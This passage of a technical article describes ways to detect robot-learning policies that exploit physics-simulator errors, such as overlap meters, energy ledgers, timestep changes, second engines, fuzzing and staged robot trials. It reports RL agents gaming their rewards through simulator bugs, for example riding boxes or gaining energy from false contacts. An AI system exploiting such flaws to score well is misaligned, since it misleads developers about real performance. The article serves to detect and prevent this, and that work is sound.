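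D-Grasp comes closest to reporting how deep the detailed hand shape sinks into the object while the policy is running, but it doesn't measure this directly. It reports zero overlap inside the simulator, which used simplified shapes for speed, and then measures the overlap between the detailed shapes in a single frame outside the simulator. ArtiGrasp omits the overlap measurement because the methods it compares include a physics simulation "which exhibits no interpenetration", an assumption that few engines justify.

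Without such a measurement, a success rate can be misleading, as D-Grasp's developers warned about objects stuck inside the simulated hand. Abuelsamen gives another example, a handover policy by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues. Its often-quoted 94% success rate comes from 100 simulated runs with one object, a short prism, and no real robot. The rate includes runs in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the giver's hand.

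Abuelsamen's rule is that a quantity the policy is trained to optimize cannot also be used to evaluate it. In PhysHOI, which trains simulated bodies to imitate recorded human interactions with objects, a policy could score best on the imitation reward by never touching the object, because contact disturbs the movement it has to copy. Likewise, if training penalizes overlap, the amount of overlap cannot be used to evaluate the policy.

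### An overlap meter outside the reward

Abuelsamen proposes measuring overlap in 100 simulated rollouts of the finished policy. The program places points densely on the surfaces and records the maximum and average depth of overlap in each rollout, along with the share of frames in which the overlap is deeper than 2 mm. It must not affect the reward or the rules that end a run. The calculation takes a few lines of code and does not slow down training. Nobody has yet tried the full protocol.

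The 2 mm limit is only a convention. In GRAB, a dataset of recorded human grasps, the average overlap is 3.25 mm by a similar measurement, because of errors in fitting a hand model to the recordings. A fixed limit is therefore less useful than two comparisons within the same set of rollouts. If the rollouts with the highest return also have the deepest overlap, the policy may be exploiting the overlap. If the success rate collapses when rollouts with deep overlap count as failures, most of the successes were false.

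A meter that uses the engine's simplified shapes cannot detect when the visible bodies pass through each other, while one that uses the detailed shapes may report overlap that the engine could not have prevented. Measuring overlap with both sets of shapes distinguishes these cases.

The meter can also miss a fast body passing through a wall. With a timestep of 8 ms, a 3 mm ball moving at 1 m/s can jump through a 3 mm wall without overlapping it at any update. Developers therefore have to check whether a body's path between updates crosses a wall, too.

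Engines often report their own overlap depth, which can be wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* traced failures in which a can shot out of a basket after a robot put it in. The engine, PhysX, reported a typical overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket wall. In the cases the team traced, the two collision shapes were typically 15 mm apart. The cause was a fixed threshold in the distance calculation, which mishandled the small triangles of thin walls. A developer can detect this kind of false contact by comparing the engine's depth with an independent measurement.

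### An energy ledger

Some exploits need hardly any overlap, for example those that gain energy from a badly timed bounce. An energy ledger compares the energy that the robot and objects gain with the work that the motors do. For each timestep,

unexplained energy = ΔE − W

where ΔE is the change in the total kinetic and potential energy, and W is the work of the motors and of any random pushes that the developers apply. Friction, damping and real impacts only remove energy, so the result should be zero or negative apart from small numerical errors.

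The work of a motor that exerts a torque τ on a joint is

W = h · τ · (old speed + new speed) / 2

where h is the timestep. If the program used only the new speed, it would overestimate the work of a motor that speeds up a joint, and the surplus could hide a false gain.

In the earlier contact example, the 1 kg body arrived with 0.50 joules and left with 0.77. No motor acted on it, so 0.27 joules in the ledger are unexplained. In a more extreme case, the can in the basket sped up from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one timestep, gaining 2.4 joules, while no part of the robot touched it.

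Losses elsewhere can hide a gain. If joint friction removes 1 joule while a false contact adds 0.3, the total looks normal. A separate ledger for each contact avoids this. If a contact pushes body A with force F and body B with the opposite force, its work on the pair during one timestep is

h · F · (velocity of A − velocity of B)

with each velocity taken at the point of contact and averaged over the timestep as before. A compressed contact can return energy that it stored a moment earlier, so the program has to add up the work from first touch to separation. A positive total means that the contact created energy.

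*PhysCodeBench* (2026) applies similar checks to simulation programs written by AI models. Among other things, it tests whether they conserve energy and momentum to within 5%, applying each check only to scenarios in which the quantity should be conserved. SimuGuard, the tool used in the basket study, checks speed instead of energy. It flags an object that starts moving at a contact if its speed is more than 1.5 times what its fall or the body carrying it can explain. The monitoring adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to every 4-millisecond timestep, or about two to three minutes for each simulated minute, which is acceptable for a hundred test runs but not for training.

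An energy ledger does not detect exploits that create no energy, such as slowly pushing a peg through a wall. It also would not have detected the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes, because the force that drove each agent accounted for the energy. A momentum ledger would have detected them, since nothing pushed back on the box or the ground.

### Smaller timesteps and more solver iterations

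Halving the timestep tests for errors caused by large steps. The developer runs the policy again with twice as many physics steps per action, so that the time between actions stays the same, and compares the returns. A policy that depended on the energy gain in the contact example would lose most of its advantage. Raising the solver's iteration limit tests for errors caused by stopping the solver before it converges. Both changes slow the simulation, which matters much less in a test than in training.

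Many artifacts survive both changes. A filled cavity stays filled, and a square friction limit stays square. The basket study put the can into the basket at 300 positions, without a robot, and counted how often the engine threw it out:

| Simulation | Can thrown out | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX with the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
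| Overlap removed at no more than 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo with default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the speed, presumably because the solver responded more completely to a contact that did not exist. Because PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step, halving the timestep would also roughly double the speed. Making the can ten times heavier, a change far beyond the usual randomization range, left the artifact almost as frequent as before, which is direct evidence that randomizing mass does little to remove it.

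Developers can also replay the recorded motor commands instead of letting the policy react. This keeps the policy's choices fixed, but a small change in one contact soon leads to a situation that the recorded commands no longer suit. SimuGuard therefore replays a run exactly until 0.1 seconds before the suspected artifact, then changes one setting. The replay has to begin at the start of the run because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state in which bodies touch.

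When the simulator removed overlap more slowly around the artifact, 21 of one model's 40 failures with an artifact became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact became failures. The same change altered none of 133 runs without an artifact. This control matters because changing the setting can itself affect the task. When the team applied a similar limit throughout new runs, success on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of the 20 original runs had contained an artifact.

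### A second engine

Testing a policy in a second engine can reveal artifacts that no setting in the first one removes, but it requires rebuilding the robot and the task there. PolySim's results show that success can change greatly between engines even when nobody has shown that the policy uses an exploit.

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, rejected comparing engines as a way to find bugs. Two engines may model the same material differently, and implicit Euler loses energy that semi-implicit Euler keeps, so their results can differ even when both work as designed. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark that compares simulators with real measurements, notes that accuracy in earlier tests depended strongly on contact geometry, friction and engine-specific calibration. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of engine. In the basket study, Bullet pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at about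 1 m/s by default and at about 10 m/s with stronger error correction.

Comparing two simulation engines is most informative when the developer suspects a specific error, such as a wall that gives way, and measures it in both engines along with the agent's return.

### Watching the best rollouts

Watching rollouts is the easiest check, and developers can do it without a theory of what might be wrong. Krcah found the toppling poles this way. Developers should watch the rollouts with the highest return, where exploits are most likely, and a few ordinary ones for comparison. Drawing the collision shapes over the visible ones helps reveal filled cavities and hidden overlap.

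The artifact in the basket lasted a single timestep, between two camera frames, so someone watching the video could see the can fly out but not what launched it. Small gains are also hard to see on video.

Automated methods do not yet detect physics errors in video reliably. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 1,000 video clips of games, half of them with a physics error. The best method they tested classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models may do better. But most of the errors came from clips that players had posted online, and such errors are probably easier to notice than a gripper that sinks 2 mm too far into an object.

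### Searching the engine for errors

The checks so far start from a trained policy. Fuzzing instead tests the engine directly, running it on many automatically generated inputs to find errors. PHYFU reports an error when two different starting states lead to the same final state, which should not happen without friction and under the same outside forces. PHYFU also checks the gradients that some engines provide, which indicate how a change at the start would affect the result.

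Xiao and colleagues tested four engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, each on two scenes such as bouncing balls or a robot arm. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 led to errors, and the runs took 192 hours in total. About 340 of the errors showed no obvious pattern and may be false alarms. By publication, the team and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs, two of which the developers had fixed.

An agent could exploit two of the bugs. When several bodies collided at once in Nimble, the solver applied each impulse twice, which doubled the change in velocity. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each timestep, and a user had already complained that this caused poor training results. Brax's developers called the problem "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". Randomizing mass or friction would not correct either error.

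PHYFU's rule excludes friction, so it cannot test a grasp or a footstep. Many of the errors also concern the engine's gradients, which the usual training algorithm for robot hands does not use. A list of bugs does not show whether a policy for a particular task will exploit any of them.

Reinforcement learning could make the search for simulator errors more purposeful than trying random inputs. Dann and colleagues trained a policy to seek out the prediction errors of a learned simulator. In a physics engine, the reward could similarly be the unexplained energy or the overlap depth. If such an agent finds a way to gain energy with the robot's own motors, developers learn about the artifact before the task policy exploits it. The search requires an extra training run, and an agent that finds nothing may have trained too briefly.

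### Predicting transfer from recorded robot runs

None of these checks uses data from a real robot. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used recordings to predict how well a policy would work on a robot hand without running it there. Alongside each policy, they trained a neural network to predict the next movement in the randomized simulator. They then tested this network on about 500 recordings of the real hand. The score is

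−average of log P(Δs | s, a)

where P is the probability that the network gave to the change Δs that really followed from state s and action a. A lower score means that the real movements surprised the network less. The method assumes that a policy with the same training data and network design will also cope better with reality.

The team ran three policies from each of two training runs on the real hand, for 20 episodes each:

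| Training run | Days of training | Score | Average number of successful block rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| A | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| A | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| B | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| B | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| B | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

In both runs, the scores rank the policies in the same order as their performance on the robot. The range of randomization grew between the last two policies of run B, yet both the score and the performance got slightly worse. That difference is small enough to be chance. Among five older policies trained with one algorithm, the correlation between score and rotations was about −0.77, and the policy with the best score achieved 17.3 rotations while another reached 30.7. The score can identify clearly bad policies but does not reliably identify the best one.

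The score has the same weakness for detecting exploits as fitting a simulator to recordings, because it cannot directly test movements that the recordings lack. It might still reflect an exploit indirectly. A network trained on an exploiting policy's data has few examples of movements that don't exploit simulator errors, so it may predict those movements badly, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

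Later work also uses real data. In one experiment that Abuelsamen describes, a team tuned its simulator several times and trained a policy with each version. The policy trained in the version that best matched the real dynamics succeeded in 8 of 10 grasps, while the one trained in the worst match succeeded in none. Badithela and colleagues run some trials in both simulation and reality and use the differences to correct the simulated success rate. According to Abuelsamen, this saves up to a quarter of the robot trials when the paired results agree well, and none when they are unrelated.

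### Staged trials on the robot

An exploit can be dangerous on hardware, so the first trials should use low motor limits and soft or cheap objects. Developers can then raise the limits step by step and stop if the motors work much harder than they did in simulation.

A few robot trials can reveal a gross exploit. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and would do as well on the robot, the chance of five or fewer successes in ten attempts is below 0.2%. A pass is less informative, because ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of 72%. Abuelsamen calculates that measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials, and that detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials. An exploit that adds five points to the simulated success rate would therefore escape almost any practical robot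 test.

The condition of the robot also changes between trials. Zhang and colleagues ran one Rubik's Cube policy on three robot hands with varying amounts of wear and calibration error, and the policy averaged from 4.3 to 20.3 successful rotations, depending on the hand. When they compared policies for turning a block, they switched policies every five episodes so that wear affected each about equally.

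### False alarms

Any of these checks can suggest an exploit where there is none. In a well-known case, the team behind DeXtreme, an NVIDIA project that taught a robot hand to turn a cube, replayed recordings of the real hand in simulation, and the hand and the cube overlapped. Abuelsamen points out that the DeXtreme paper attributes this to errors in the camera system that recorded the cube's positions, although readers commonly blame the contact model. An estimate that is off by 5 mm can put the cube 5 mm inside a finger even if the simulated physics is perfect. The replay does not show that the contact model was accurate either, because the team could not calibrate it with incorrect positions. Developers can blame the engine for an overlap in such a replay only if they know that the overlap is larger than the measurement error.

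Overlap can also be real but harmless. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms, placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 38 mm deep. The objects came to rest before the policy acted, and the policy succeeded about as often from these positions (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%). An overlap meter should therefore start at the policy's first action.

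The accuracy of SimuGuard's flags can vary greatly between tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 37 of 40 flagged events in the basket task, but only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked in two other benchmarks. In one of those benchmarks, 8 of 62 flags at contacts less than 3 mm deep were correct, compared with 24 of 38 at deeper contacts. SimuGuard missed only one artifact among 200 unflagged runs, so it is useful for choosing which runs a person should look at.

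### An order for a small team

The checks differ in the errors they detect, so no single one can replace the others:

| Error | Overlap meter | Energy ledger | Half the timestep | Second engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg pressed through a wall | Yes | No | Only if large steps cause the overlap | If its wall is solid |
| Energy from a well-timed bounce | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If it computes the contact differently |
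| False contact in PhysX | Only by comparison with the engine's own figure | Yes | No | Yes, ejections are rare in MuJoCo |
| Friction too strong along diagonals | No | No | No | If its friction limit is round |
| Riding on a box | No | No | No | Not if the same force drives the agent |
| Motors that respond instantly | No | No | No | Not if it uses the same description of the robot |

A small team can start with the checks that cost least and leave the robot until last:

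1. Confirm which settings the training run used. Abuelsamen found that in 8 of 63 papers with readable code, the code differs from the paper. One released configuration sets a random disturbance force to zero, although the paper describes training with it.
2. Watch the ten rollouts with the highest return and ten random ones, with the collision shapes visible.
3. Measure overlap and unexplained energy in 100 rollouts, and compare those with high and low returns.
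4. Repeat these rollouts with half the timestep and more solver iterations. Include a simple hand-written controller as a control, since a change that also makes the controller fail has probably altered the task.
5. If recordings of the real robot exist, compute how well a model trained in the simulator predicts them.
6. Use a second engine if the robot's description already exists for it, or to follow up a specific suspicion.
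7. Run about ten cautious trials on the robot, and more if a decision depends on a small difference.

If a check reveals an exploit, the team has to repair the simulator or the reward, train again and repeat all the checks, because the new policy may have found a different error.

A policy that passes every check can still depend on an error that none of them measures, such as a missing battery model or a friction limit that both engines get wrong. It may also use an exploit only rarely. If 100 rollouts contain no deep overlap, the true rate could still be about 3%. The rollouts cover only the situations the team thought to simulate, and the result does not carry over if the policy is trained further.

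Repeated use also weakens the checks. If a team discards every policy that fails and trains new ones until one passes, it is selecting for policies that pass. By Abuelsamen's rule, the checks are then no longer an independent test of the policy. Reserving one check for the final policy preserves some independent evidence.
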